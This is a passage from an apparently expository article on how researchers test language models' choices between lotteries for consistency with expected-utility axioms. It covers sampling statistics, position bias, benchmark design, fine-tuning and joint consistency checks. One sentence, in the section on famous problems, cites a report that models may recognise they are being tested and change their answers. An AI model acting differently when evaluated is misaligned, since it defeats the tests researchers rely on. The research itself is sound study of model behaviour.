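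Suppose a researcher samples 100 answers from each menu, divided equally among the orders, and position bias is negligible.

| Menu | L | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| L and M | 60 | 40 | – |
| L, M and N | 45 | 50 | 5 |

The favourite has changed from L to M. To test whether the odds between them have shifted, the researcher leaves out the answers that chose N and compares L's share of the rest. It is 60 out of 100, or 60%, on the first menu and 45 out of 95, or 47.4%, on the second. Over both menus together L's share is 105 out of 195, or 53.8%. If the odds had not changed, the standard error of the difference would be

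√(0.538 × 0.462 × (1/100 + 1/95)) = 0.071.

The difference is 0.126, so z = 0.126 / 0.071 ≈ 1.8. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the researcher has not shown that N had any effect.

With 400 answers per menu and the same shares, z doubles to 3.5, and chance would produce a difference this large less than once in 2,000 experiments. If these shares are the model's true probabilities, an experiment will detect the shift 42% of the time with 100 answers per menu and 94% of the time with 400.

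That settles whether the odds shifted, but showing that the favourite changed is harder. On the larger menu M leads by only 50 to 45, which gives z = 0.5. With 400 answers in the same proportions, the lead would be 200 to 180 and z would still be only 1.0. The researcher would need about 1,500 answers from that menu to be confident that M is ahead.

Counting how often single answers change is a poor substitute for this test. With the shares in the table, an answer from the first menu and an answer from the second disagree about L and M 51% of the time, only slightly more than the 48% expected from asking the same question twice. The direction of the changes is more informative, because the answer goes from L to M in 32% of cases and from M to L in 19%, whereas asking the same question twice would give 24% each way.

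The calculation also assumes that all the answers to a menu are independent draws with the same probabilities. If they come from ten wordings that affect the model differently, they provide less evidence than the same number of independent draws would. Rajput and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by averaging the repeats and orders for each question and treating the question as one observation. They also fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. This matters when there are many comparisons, since a researcher who tests 20 unrelated pairs at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one effect where none exists.

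### Changing the wording and the thinking mode

Song and colleagues wrote each pair of gambles in six formats, giving the probability as a fraction or a percentage and the prize as a bare number, with the word "dollars" or with a dollar sign. Buchanan and Foster tried three versions of their instructions. Small changes like these can have large effects. With the original wording, Gemma 2 9B chose almost evenly between identical investments, but with a neutral paraphrase it strongly favoured one label. A compact layout removed most of Ministral 3 8B's bias. The correction for order therefore has to be repeated for each wording, and a menu effect is more convincing if it has the same direction in all of them.

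The evidence on whether reasoning reduces position bias is mixed. Ge and colleagues compared 20 models and found that those trained for mathematical reasoning made nearly the same choices in either order, while conversational models often did not. But when Buchanan and Foster told four small models to explain their reasoning before answering, the position bias grew, rising from 0.17 to 2.63 on the log-odds scale for Llama 3.1 8B. Part of the increase may come from reasoning making the final answer more decisive in general, but in all four models the bias grew by a larger factor than the effect of the expected return. Asking an ordinary model to explain itself evidently differs from using a model trained to reason, so a researcher should test the two separately.

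### Why a stated objective changes the test

Tak and colleagues included the sentence "Your goal should be to maximize your monetary gain" in their test of mixture independence. They explain that the test needed lotteries with a known order of preference. One of their questions offered a choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise. This is a choice between $30 and $20 with a 33% chance of $10 mixed into both options.

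With that instruction the question has a correct answer, because the expected values are $23.40 and $16.70. A model that follows the instruction and gets the arithmetic right will satisfy the axiom whatever it would have preferred otherwise, and a model that fails has miscalculated or ignored the instruction. The instruction isn't even needed in this example, because the first option is better for anyone who prefers more money to less. Agent one, which violates the axiom in common-ratio pairs because it distorts probabilities, would also pass.

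Leaving out the objective causes a different problem, because the model then has to decide whose money is at stake. Tak and colleagues print the reasoning of Qwen3-8B when it had to choose between $20 and $30. The reasoning included the point that an AI cannot receive money and ended with "Indifferent", but the final answer was $30. They also report that reasoning models tend to maximise expected value without being told to. Such a model may pass both independence tests because it calculates well. A researcher can check for this by seeing whether it switches between lotteries exactly where their expected values are equal.

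It makes sense to ask the question both with and without a stated objective. A reversal that appears only without an objective may reflect an unstable preference or an unclear question. If the model still reverses its choice when told to maximise expected winnings, it has made a mistake, which is useful to know for anyone who wants to delegate such decisions.

### Famous problems in the training text

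Allais's problems appear in many textbooks and articles, often with the usual human answers and an explanation of why they violate the axiom. A model that has learned this material could reproduce the human pattern or avoid it, and either way its answers would not show how it handles an unfamiliar choice. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) adds that models may recognise that they are being tested and change their answers.

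Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested for such effects using several classic psychology experiments, each in its textbook form and in a version with invented content. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task. One was Solomon Asch's conformity study, in which many people go along with a group that gives an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group when the prompt did not name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the model conformed 83% of the time in the textbook version and 39% in the invented one.

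The name may have prompted the model to recall Asch's results, or the word "conformity" may have worked as an instruction. Another result is clearer evidence of recall. When the prompt named the experiment and also described Llama 3.3 70B as agreeable, the model conformed 46% of the time in the textbook version but only 4% in the invented one. But invented content does not always weaken an effect. In Bose's test of framing, which describes the same outcomes as gains or as losses, naming the experiment produced a larger effect with invented content.

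A test of independence can use this design by giving the model both the classic problem and a disguised version of it, without naming Allais or the axiom. Ge and colleagues used gambles that resembled the classic ones without copying them. Song and colleagues took some of their gambles directly from a well-known 1969 experiment by Tversky, so those gambles may have been in their models' training data.

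The disguise should change as little of the problem as possible, because the human experiments show that Allais's effects depend on the exact prizes and probabilities. Multiplying every prize by 1.37 turns the choice between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000 into one between $4,110 for sure and an 80% chance of $5,480. A chooser with square-root utility will make the same choice in both, and so will agent one, since the change multiplies the value of every option by the same factor. The probabilities are still recognisable, but changing them too would make it harder to tell whether a different answer came from the disguise or from the new odds.

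## Adding a third lottery to the list shown to a language model

In 2024, Raman and colleagues published STEER, a benchmark that divides economic rationality into 64 elements, from arithmetic to auction design, and has test questions for 49 of them. The strongest of the 14 models they tested was GPT-4 Turbo, so the scores are now out of date. The questions on independence are still useful because they show how hard it is to write a multiple-choice test of a preference.

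### STEER's travel question

Two of the elements test menu independence, one for certain options and the other, called "Independence over Lotteries", for risky options. The published example for risky options is a choice between two trips. Option A has an 80% chance of sunny weather at a beach, and Option B has a 45% chance of good snow at a ski resort. The model is asked to choose, then asked again after Option C, a 67% chance of sunny weather at a beach, is added.

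Option C is a decoy for A. It offers the same good outcome with a lower probability, so nobody who likes sun has a reason to prefer it to A. It may be better or worse than B, depending on how much the traveller likes skiing. If models respond to decoys as people do, adding C should make some that chose the ski resort switch to the beach.

The example for options with certain outcomes has the same structure. The first phone has quality 90 and costs $1,000, and the second has quality 100 and costs $1,250. The third, added later, has quality 80 and costs $1,100, so it is worse and more expensive than the first but cheaper than the second.

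To test mixture independence instead, a researcher could keep the same trips and toss a fair coin to decide whether the traveller gets the trip she picked or Option C. Picking A would then give her a 73.5% chance of sun at a beach and a 26.5% chance of rain there. Picking B would give her a 22.5% chance of good snow, a 27.5% chance of poor snow, a 33.5% chance of sun at a beach and a 16.5% chance of rain there. STEER tests mixture independence in a different part of the benchmark, under the name "Avoidance of the Certainty Effect".

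### Which answer is correct

Every STEER question is supposed to have exactly one correct answer. Raman and colleagues generally derive it from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and they assume utility is linear in money where the axioms leave the answer open. Neither the axioms nor this assumption determines whether a beach is better than a ski resort, so the correct answer to the second travel question depends on the answer to the first.

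| First choice | Second choice | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | Consistent with menu independence |
| B | B | Consistent with menu independence |
| B | A | Violation, towards the option that dominates the decoy |
| A | B | Violation, away from that option |
| A or B | C | Choice of a dominated option |

Picking C, as in the last row, is a different mistake. It doesn't show whether the model still prefers A to B. An answer key that simply requires the model to repeat its first choice counts this mistake as a failure of independence.

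Raman and colleagues do not explain how they fixed the answer for this element. In *Rationality Report Cards*, Leyton-Brown (2024), one of STEER's designers, shows two solutions to a similar problem in a question about trading gifts. The tester can state the model's earlier choice or have the model make it. In the first version, the prompt stated that GPT-3.5 Turbo had once refused to trade sunglasses for a baseball cap. It now had a cap and could trade it for sunglasses, but kept the cap. In the second version, the model traded a cap for sunglasses, giving as its reason that it preferred sunglasses. When the same situation came up a year later in the story, it traded sunglasses for a cap and gave the same reason.

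Stating the earlier choice gives the question a definite answer, but the question then tests whether the model can apply a preference that someone else has supplied. Asking the model to make that choice, as the travel example does, tests the model's own preference.

As printed, though, the example puts both questions into one passage. A model given the whole passage has Option C in its input before it answers either question, so its first choice is not really from a menu of two. The decoy may already have shifted that choice from the ski resort to the beach. If so, the model would choose the beach both times and appear to satisfy menu independence. Asking the questions one after the other would avoid this, but the first answer could then influence the second.

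### How STEER generated and scored its questions

The researchers wrote templates by hand and gave them to GPT-4 Turbo, which produced new versions with different stories. In Leyton-Brown's slides, the templates have blanks in place of most numbers. Software removed versions with formatting errors. The team then checked a random 10% of the rest, and two people judged 98.5% of those questions to be valid.

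Blanks are particularly difficult for this element because the numbers that fill them determine what kind of option C is. If C's chance of sun were 90% instead of 67%, C would be better than A, and a model that had chosen A would be right to switch to C. A valid question therefore needs a rule for the numbers as well as a sensible story.

GPT-4 Turbo answered 64% of the whole benchmark correctly and GPT-3.5 Turbo 62%. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters did not reliably beat random guessing. The published paper gives no separate score for independence over lotteries, and an earlier preprint shows results for the group of elements that includes it only in a chart.

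The scoring formula would also make such a number hard to interpret. To allow for lucky guesses, Raman and colleagues subtract the accuracy of random guessing from the model's accuracy and divide by the accuracy of random guessing. Their stated range of −1 to 1 is correct for questions with two options, but with three options a perfect model would score (1 − ⅓) / ⅓ = 2.

Even a perfect score would not be strong evidence of menu independence. A model that strongly prefers beaches chooses A both times whether or not the decoy affects it. STEER also ran its models at temperature 0, so it could detect an effect only when the model switched its choice.

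The follow-up benchmark, *STEER-ME* (2025), instead tests 27 models on 58 elements of microeconomics, mainly the logic of supply and demand. It generates new questions to reduce the risk that models have seen them in training.

### Twelve models choosing between portfolios

Buchanan and Foster avoided most of these problems in July 2026 by measuring choice probabilities on separate menus. They asked each model to choose an investment portfolio for the year and reply with a single letter. A typical choice was between an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10% and an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The second portfolio pays more on average but is riskier, because standard deviation measures how widely returns vary.

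They then added a portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than both of the others. Both original options dominate it, so it is not a decoy. It matches the control lottery, listed earlier, used to test whether *any* third option shifts the odds. Wedell's experiments and the brain-scanner study by Mohr's team found no significant effect of such an option on people's choices.

A mean and a standard deviation do not fully describe a lottery, since many different lists of outcomes can share both. Buchanan and Foster point out that someone who enjoys risk might prefer the portfolio they call dominated. This was not a problem here because all twelve models were averse to risk. When a two-option menu contained a dominated portfolio, every model gave the better one a higher probability.

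Call the original portfolios L and M and the added one N. Buchanan and Foster compare the log-odds of L against M on the two menus:

D = ln[ p(L | {L, M}) / p(M | {L, M}) ] − ln[ p(L | {L, M, N}) / p(M | {L, M, N}) ].

They correct for option order and then convert the difference into a score,

I = 2 / (1 + exp(|D|)).

If adding N leaves the odds unchanged, D is 0 and the score I is 1. The score approaches 0 as the change grows. The odds change by a factor of exp(|D|), which equals 2/I − 1.

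If a model was evenly split between L and M before N was added, the score is twice the less popular portfolio's share afterward, not counting answers that choose N. A score of 0.5 means that a 50–50 split became 75–25.

| Model | Score | Equivalent change in odds | What a 50–50 split would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 15.4 times | 94–6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 5.6 times | 85–15 |
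| Qwen3-14B | 0.322 | 5.2 times | 84–16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 5.1 times | 84–16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.498 | 3.0 times | 75–25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.503 | 3.0 times | 75–25 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.586 | 2.4 times | 71–29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.644 | 2.1 times | 68–32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.763 | 1.6 times | 62–38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.802 | 1.5 times | 60–40 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.824 | 1.4 times | 59–41 |
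| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 1.2 times | 54–46 |

The scores are averages over many pairs of portfolios, so the last two columns are only a rough guide. Suppose adding N changes the odds by a factor of 1.2 in half the pairs and by a factor of 20 in the other half. The scores are 0.909 and 0.095, which average 0.502. That average suggests a threefold change, although no pair's odds changed by a factor of three. The score also does not show whether N pushed a model towards the safer portfolio or the riskier one.

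Ignoring direction also makes the scores hard to compare with the human results. If N moved people towards L in half the pairs and towards M in the rest, the changes would cancel in an average share, but here every change lowers the score.

### Sampling noise and wording

Noise lowers the score for the same reason. This matters only for the Claude and GPT models, whose scores are calculated from 50 sampled answers per menu instead of token probabilities.

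Suppose a model chooses L and M equally often, N has no effect, and a researcher has 50 answers from each menu. The standard error is 0.28 for each log-odds and 0.4 for their difference. The average score would then be about 0.84 instead of 1, or about 0.75 for a model that chooses one portfolio 90% of the time. Pooling several orders would reduce the noise, but the Claude and GPT scores probably still overstate the effect of N. The scores are too low, though, for noise of this size to explain them fully.

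Adding a third portfolio also complicates the test by changing the instructions, which have to allow a third answer. Buchanan and Foster repeated the test on the open-weight models with two other versions of their instructions. Gemma 4's score rose from 0.122 to 0.281 with one and 0.260 with the other, which reduces the equivalent change in odds from a factor of about 15 to a factor of between 6 and 7. Most of the other scores moved less, and Gemma 4 had the lowest score in all three versions.

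The violations therefore occur under more than one set of instructions. But the experiment uses only one type of added option and has no control that lengthens the question without adding a portfolio, so it cannot separate the effect of N's return and risk from the effect of having a third item on the list.

### When a shift in the odds becomes a reversal

A 15-fold change in the odds does not necessarily change which portfolio a model prefers. If a model favours L over M by 400 to 1 and the odds fall by a factor of 15.4, it still favours L by 26 to 1. If it favours L by only 3 to 1, the same change makes it favour M by about 5 to 1.

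Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of the models' preferences is fairly stable but the strength of those preferences is not, and that the instability shows only when a model is nearly indifferent between the options. They do not report how often adding N reversed a preference. The models ranked portfolios consistently across two-option menus, with few cycles in which a model preferred one portfolio to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. But those menus had no third option, so these results are not evidence about the effect of adding one.

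The scores themselves are a poor guide to which models are most likely to reverse. Some models are much more decisive than others, and a decisive model can absorb a much larger change in the odds. Buchanan and Foster's estimates make it possible to allow for this. They give each portfolio the utility

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation and β is the model's aversion to risk. One point of utility is worth roughly one percentage point of expected return. They then estimate a number κ such that the log-odds of L against M are κ times the difference in utility. The larger κ is, the more decisive the model.

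Adding N reverses a preference if it shifts the log-odds against the favourite by more than the original gap. Dividing |D| by κ converts the shift to points of utility, which gives the size of gap it could overturn. The last column of the table lists this figure for the open-weight models, using the |D| that corresponds to each average score.

| Model | Decisiveness, κ | Score | Shift in points of utility |
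|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.920 | 4.2 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.824 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.162 | 0.763 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 0.327 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.311 | 0.644 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.632 | 0.322 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 0.122 | 1.8 |

Gemma 4 has the worst score but the smallest shift in utility. If L is better than M by three points, Gemma 4's odds of choosing L are 85 to 1, and a typical adverse shift lowers them to 5.5 to 1. Llama 3.1 8B's odds of choosing L are only 1.12 to 1, or 53% to 47%, so a much smaller change in the odds is enough to make M the more likely choice, by 51% to 49%.

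That reversal is real but so small that detecting it would take thousands of sampled answers. The conversion is also approximate, since it starts from an average score and uses values of κ estimated on other menus. Still, the scores do not show which models keep their preferences most reliably, because in this group the order of the scores is almost exactly the reverse of the order of decisiveness.

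Buchanan and Foster also have experimental evidence that decisiveness matters. They trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same nearly neutral attitude to risk, but with κ set to 1, 2 or 4. The copies scored 0.948, 0.857 and 0.496 respectively. If N had shifted utility by the same amount in all three, the most decisive copy would have scored about 0.80. Its lower score suggests that training for larger gaps also made the model's valuations less stable when the menu changed.

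### Is position bias to blame?

Buchanan and Foster offer a different explanation. They report that the scores "covary strongly" with the results of their position-bias test on identical portfolios, and suggest that the same sensitivity to position causes both failures. The position test uses a similar scale, on which a model scores 1 if it gives both labels equal probability and close to 0 if it gives one label nearly all the probability.

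Gemma 4 fits this explanation, with a position score of 0.000. So does Llama 3.1 8B, which had the best score on both tests. But Gemma 2 9B scored 0.797 on position and only 0.327 on menu independence, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.000 and 0.802. Across all twelve models, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.24, or about 0.4 by rank. With so few models, neither is clearly different from zero.

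The changes in wording are a better test, because they alter position bias within a single model. The compact layout that removed most of Ministral 3 8B's position bias raised its menu-independence score only from 0.824 to 0.860. The neutral paraphrase that gave Gemma 2 9B a strong position bias barely changed its score, from 0.327 to 0.349. If position bias were the main cause, these scores should have moved much more.

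Position could still affect choices in other ways. A three-option menu has a middle position, which a two-option menu lacks, and the test with identical portfolios does not measure how a model treats it. If the effect of position varied between portfolios, the correction for order would not fully remove it.

### Training a model to ignore the added portfolio

The researchers also tried to remove the effect by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected examples. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose between two portfolios according to the utility formula, with β close to zero. After this training, the formula explained 99.97% of the variation in the model's log-odds on two-option menus. But the model's menu-independence score was only 0.355, equivalent to a 4.6-fold change in the odds.

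The model's pairwise preferences fit a utility function almost perfectly, but its choices still depend on which other lotteries are listed. Measuring its preferences between pairs more precisely would not have revealed this dependence.

In a second attempt, Buchanan and Foster added several penalties to the training. One applied when the odds between L and M on a three-option menu, averaged over all six orders, differed from the model's own odds on the two-option menu. Others applied to position bias and inconsistent rankings. The score rose to 0.948, equivalent to the odds changing by a factor of about 1.1. They had also enlarged the set of training examples, so the improvement may not be due to the penalties alone.

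A version trained to be more averse to risk improved less, from 0.587 to 0.800, which is below the untrained model's 0.920. This does not look like a failure once decisiveness is taken into account, because the trained version was almost 19 times as decisive and its shift in utility had fallen from 4.2 points to about 0.6.

The researchers tested the trained models on new menus, but these described portfolios in the same way as the training menus and included a third option that both others dominated. Success on these menus doesn't show that the models would also ignore a decoy, or an option added to a question about something other than investments.

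### Answers given without reasoning

All twelve models answered in a single token, without writing out any reasoning. Buchanan and Foster chose models that were available in June 2026 and did not use a thinking mode. They say they measured the preference a model has before it deliberates, and they leave open whether the same preference guides longer reasoning. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the stronger reasoning models in use at the end of 2026.

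In their test, four small models became more decisive when they explained themselves before choosing, although Gemma 2 9B changed only slightly. Llama 3.1 8B's κ rose from 0.039 to 0.182. The test did not cover menu independence, but if adding N shifted Llama's utility by the same 4.2 points as before, its score would fall from 0.920 to about 0.64, even though the risk of a reversal would be unchanged. A comparison of models with and without reasoning should therefore count reversals directly, or at least express the shift in units of utility.

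## Mixing a common lottery into both options shown to a language model

Tang and Kejriwal (2023), in *A Pilot Evaluation of ChatGPT and DALL-E 2*, ran an early test of mixture independence on a language model. They told ChatGPT that the user preferred a watch to an egg, then described two bets. One gave a 50% chance of the watch and a 50% chance of a computer, and the other replaced the watch with the egg. ChatGPT recommended the bet with the watch. When they reversed the stated preference, it recommended the bet with the egg, so both answers agreed with the axiom.

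The explanations were less convincing. Each time, ChatGPT described the chance of a computer as a bonus of the bet it recommended, although both bets offered it. In a separate test of transitivity, each bet again included a 50% chance of a computer. The user preferred a bet on a car to one on a TV, and the TV bet to one on an egg. ChatGPT concluded that the user had no preference between the car bet and the egg bet, because both offered the computer. This reasoning violates mixture independence, since adding the same prize to two bets cannot make them equally good if one was better without it.

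### Allais's problems and common-ratio pairs

*A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT* reports how text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, answered Allais's problems. The model's answers violated the independence axiom, but in the opposite direction from most people's. Recall of the human answers in textbooks does not explain this, because it would have produced the usual pattern.

STEER's test of mixture independence, "Avoidance of the Certainty Effect", is a common-ratio pair. The model first chooses between $30 for sure and an 80% chance of $45, then between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. Agent one, the chooser with prospect theory's probability weights and linear utility, fails this test. It takes the sure $30 in the first problem because it values the 80% chance of $45 at only 27.3. In the second, it takes the chance of $45, which it values at 11.7, over the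 chance of $30, which it values at 8.7.

Raman and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo's normalised accuracy on these questions was 0.079 when it answered directly and 0.508 when it explained its reasoning. Because this score is relative to random guessing, the percentage of correct answers it represents depends on how many answers were possible. That percentage rose from 54% to 75% if there were two possible answers, but only from 27% to 38% if there were four, one for every combination of choices.

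The improvement may also have little to do with consistency. The riskier option has the higher expected value in both problems, at $36 against $30 and $9 against $7.50. If STEER's usual assumption of linear utility applies here, a model that chose the $30 prize both times would lose marks even though its choices satisfy the axiom. Explaining its reasoning may have led GPT-4 Turbo to calculate expected values more often. Its score on a related element, which compares attitudes to risk over gains and losses, rose at the same time from 0.390 to 0.865.

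In 2025 Puutio and Do tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, GPT-Mini and DeepSeek on Allais-type lotteries and three other aspects of rational choice, collecting 1,600 answers. On average the models violated independence 36% of the time. Puutio and Do describe this as close to human behaviour and suggest that such irrationality comes from training models to predict the next token.

Noise could produce the same rate of conflicting answers. A model that prefers the safer option in both problems but chooses it only 76% of the time will give conflicting answers in 36% of pairs. To rule this out, a researcher would need to know how often the models changed their answers to identical questions, and whether most of the switches went in one direction. The proposed cause, next-token prediction, is also doubtful, because models trained to reason predict the next token too, yet make very different choices about risk.

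### Thinking mode and the axiom

In January 2026, Tak and colleagues ran the largest comparison of models with and without thinking mode, testing each of the four axioms separately. Their models included Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with thinking mode on and off, a Llama 3.1 model without thinking mode, and two versions of Olmo 3 7B, one trained to reason and one trained only to follow instructions.

To test independence, the researchers asked each model to choose between L and M, and then between L mixed with N and M mixed with N. The model could answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent". Its score was the share of cases in which mixing left its preference unchanged. The researchers always took the most probable token at each step, so random sampling could not cause a switch. They describe asking questions in both orders only for the completeness axiom, so position bias could still have affected the independence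 results.

Models in thinking mode followed the axioms more often, across model families and sizes. The researchers chart the scores for each axiom without stating the numbers.

The strength of this evidence about independence depends on how hard the questions were. As explained earlier, even agent one passes the printed example, which mixes a 33% chance of $10 into a choice between $30 and $20. Agent one would pass any question in which L and M are both certain outcomes, whatever N is and however likely it is. The watch and egg examples have the same weakness. A question can detect preferences like those in Allais's problems only if at least one of the two original options is risky.

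A harder question could use the same three amounts:

| Problem | Safer option | Riskier option | Expected values | Values to agent one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmixed | $20 for sure | 60% chance of $30, otherwise $10 | $20 and $22 | 20 and 19.5 |
| Mixed with $10, 75% probability | 25% chance of $20, otherwise $10 | 15% chance of $30, otherwise $10 | $12.50 and $13 | 12.9 and 14.5 |

Agent one switches from the safer option to the riskier one. A model that follows an instruction to maximise money takes the riskier option both times, so the question still has a correct answer.

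A model's failures are more informative on easy questions. If a model chooses $30 over $20 and then prefers the mixture containing $20, it has misread the question or used something other than the money to decide. The choice is not evidence of a preference for certainty.

Other experiments by the same researchers suggest that models without thinking mode often do this. When offered a sure amount or a gamble whose expected value was 5% to 15% higher or lower, these models often chose the gamble at about the same rate whether it was better or worse than the sure amount. When a gamble could lose money, some of them appeared more willing to accept it as the possible loss grew. In a choice between two urns, the instruction-following version of Olmo 3 chose mostly according to the order of the options. Errors like these would produce violations of independence in a model with no stable preference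 about risk.

### Why calculating expected value is enough

An expected-value maximiser always satisfies mixture independence, so a model can pass the test by calculating each option's expected value and choosing the higher one. It doesn't need to compare its answers or identify the lottery that the two options share.

Qwen3-4B seems to pass this way in thinking mode. Tak and colleagues found the sure amounts it treated as equal to various gambles and used them to estimate how it weighted probabilities. The weights were close to the stated probabilities, and its utility was close to linear in money. This is better evidence about independence than the $30 question, because agent one breaks the axiom by distorting probabilities.

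A prompt can override this default tendency. When the researchers told the same model to act afraid, it gave little weight even to likely prizes. Emotional prompts modestly reduced its overall compliance with the four axioms, and stronger ones reduced it more.

Ge and colleagues found the same link between reasoning and expected value in a wider group of 20 models. They asked the models and 360 people about the same three pairs of lotteries, first as gains and then as losses.

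| Option A | Option B | Expected values |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 and $32.64 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for sure | $4,000 and $3,500 |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 and $0.80 |

Among the leading models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made choices that correlated with those of an expected-value maximiser at between 0.86 and 1. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models and 0.14 for people. The researchers attribute the low human figure to their choice of problems, which resemble ones where people are known to depart from expected value.

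Training in mathematical reasoning seems to explain most of the difference between the conversational and reasoning models. The instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like the conversational models, while its mathematical version behaved like the reasoning models. Asking a conversational model to explain itself had a smaller and less consistent effect. A one-sentence explanation brought most of these models closer to expected value, but a mathematical explanation often helped less.

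None of these pairs is a mixture of another, so the experiment does not test independence. A model that agrees with expected value on all of these pairs could still violate the axiom, and the researchers' estimates show why.

A version of prospect theory was fitted to each model's choices. For GPT-5.1, the best fit gave a payoff of x the utility x^0.87 and set γ, the parameter of the probability weighting function, to 0.81. The correlation between the fitted choices and the real ones was 1.00. A chooser with these values picks the option with the higher expected value in all three pairs. But it would violate the independence axiom on Kahneman and Tversky's problems, because it values an 80% chance of $4,000 about 5% below a sure $3,000, and a 20% chance of $4,000 about 9% above a 25% chance of $3,000.

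This is no reason to think GPT-5.1 would switch. Three pairs are too few to identify the parameters, and a γ of 1.16, which distorts probabilities in the other direction, fitted two Olmo models almost perfectly. To infer compliance from expected-value maximisation, a researcher needs many more pairs, including some where a small distortion of the probabilities would change the answer.

The inference also depends on how the question presents the lotteries. Ge and colleagues replaced the stated probabilities with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs. The choices of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed only a little, but those of most of the open reasoning models moved much further from expected value. A model that satisfies the axiom by multiplying prizes by probabilities may stop satisfying it when the probabilities aren't stated.

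Presenting the lotteries within a story may have a similar effect. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* reports that prospect theory often predicts models' risky choices, even those of models that reason before answering. Describing outcomes as gains or losses affected choices much more in military scenarios than in civilian ones. The experiment tested framing, not mixtures, but an expected-value maximiser would have ignored both the framing and the setting. Tests of independence in reasoning models should therefore include some questions that resemble practical decisions, because bare lotteries may prompt the model to calculate.

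### Comparing a lottery with its outcomes

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues took another approach in their 2025 work on "utility engineering". They estimated a utility for each outcome and each lottery from a model's choices, then compared each lottery's utility with the expected utility of its outcomes. If the outcomes of an even gamble have utilities of 0 and 10, the gamble should have a utility of 5.

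In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) reports an earlier finding that larger models largely satisfy the expected-utility axioms, although some of the goals behind their choices were unappealing. He adds that later tests by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar still found substantial incoherence, so researchers continue to dispute how coherent the models' preferences are.

If the utility of every mixture equals the average of its parts' utilities, the model satisfies mixture independence. But a model can satisfy the axiom even when they differ, because how often it chooses an option may reflect a different scale from the one it uses for risk.

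Suppose a model's odds of choosing one option over another equal the ratio of their expected values. The model is then always more likely to choose the option with the higher expected value, so its preferences satisfy independence. But utilities estimated from its log-odds follow the logarithm of expected value. An even chance of $100 or $10 has an expected value of $55 and so a utility of 4.01, while the utilities of $100 and $10 are 4.61 and 2.30, which average 3.45. This gap looks like a violation of independence even though no preference has reversed.

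Conversely, a small average gap can hide reversals between lotteries that the model rates almost equally. The comparison usefully summarizes a large set of preferences, but a researcher still has to count reversals separately.

### Checking all the answers together

Scoring each axiom separately can miss violations of expected utility. Lim and Strzalecki (2026), in *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data*, explain why using Allais's problems, which ask about two pairs of mixtures but never about the unmixed L and M. A program that checks for direct violations of the independence axiom will therefore find none, even when no utility function can explain the answers.

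An example with three prizes, $10, $20 and $30, shows how to check the answers jointly. The zero point and unit of utility are arbitrary, so we can set the utility of $10 to 0 and that of $30 to 1, assuming that the model prefers more money. The only unknown is then v, the utility of $20, and each answer puts a limit on v.

| Options | Model's choice | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| $20 for sure, or a 30% chance of $30, a 50% chance of $20 and a 20% chance of $10 | $20 for sure | v > 0.5v + 0.3, so v > 0.6 |
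| 50% chance of $20, otherwise $10, or 30% chance of $30, otherwise $10 | The chance of $30 | 0.5v < 0.3, so v < 0.6 |

No value of v satisfies both, so the model is not maximising expected utility. The researcher did not need to ask it to choose between a sure $20 and a 60% chance of $30, the unmixed problem from which both questions are built.

The method is the same with more prizes, but there are more unknown utilities. Each answer becomes an inequality, and the researcher uses linear programming, a standard way of solving sets of linear inequalities, to check whether some set of utilities satisfies them all. Lim and Strzalecki show that computers can do this quickly and that it is easier than checking every implication of the axioms.

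Tak and colleagues' questions could be used for this kind of test. To test continuity, they offered a sure $20 against a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 in steps of five percentage points. The chance at which a model switches to the gamble is an estimate of v. If a model switches at 50%, as an expected-value maximiser would, independence implies what it should choose in nearly every other choice between lotteries over the same three amounts. Scoring continuity and independence separately doesn't use the switching point to test those choices.

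Whether a test can detect violations of expected utility depends more on the choice of prizes than on the number of questions. Lim and Strzalecki prove that if an experimenter draws every prize at random from a continuous range, any set of answers will fit expected utility with probability one. This is because each new prize adds an unknown utility, which can be chosen to explain another answer. Real experiments round their prizes, but this barely helps. In choices13k, the largest collection of human choices between pairs of lotteries, they found no violations among the 4,741 people who answered at least two questions.

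That result does not show that those people maximised expected utility, because the questions could not have revealed the kind of violation Allais found. Once Lim and Strzalecki also required people to prefer more money to less, violations became possible for 2,035 of them, and 414 committed one.

Ge and colleagues' three pairs have the same limitation. Zero is the only payoff that appears in more than one pair, so any set of choices between the gains fits some utility function, and so does any set of choices between the losses. The low correlation between people's choices and expected value is therefore not evidence against the axiom.

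A researcher can easily generate thousands of questions for a language model. To test independence, they should reuse a small set of prizes and vary the probabilities.

### Portfolio choices and unknown probabilities

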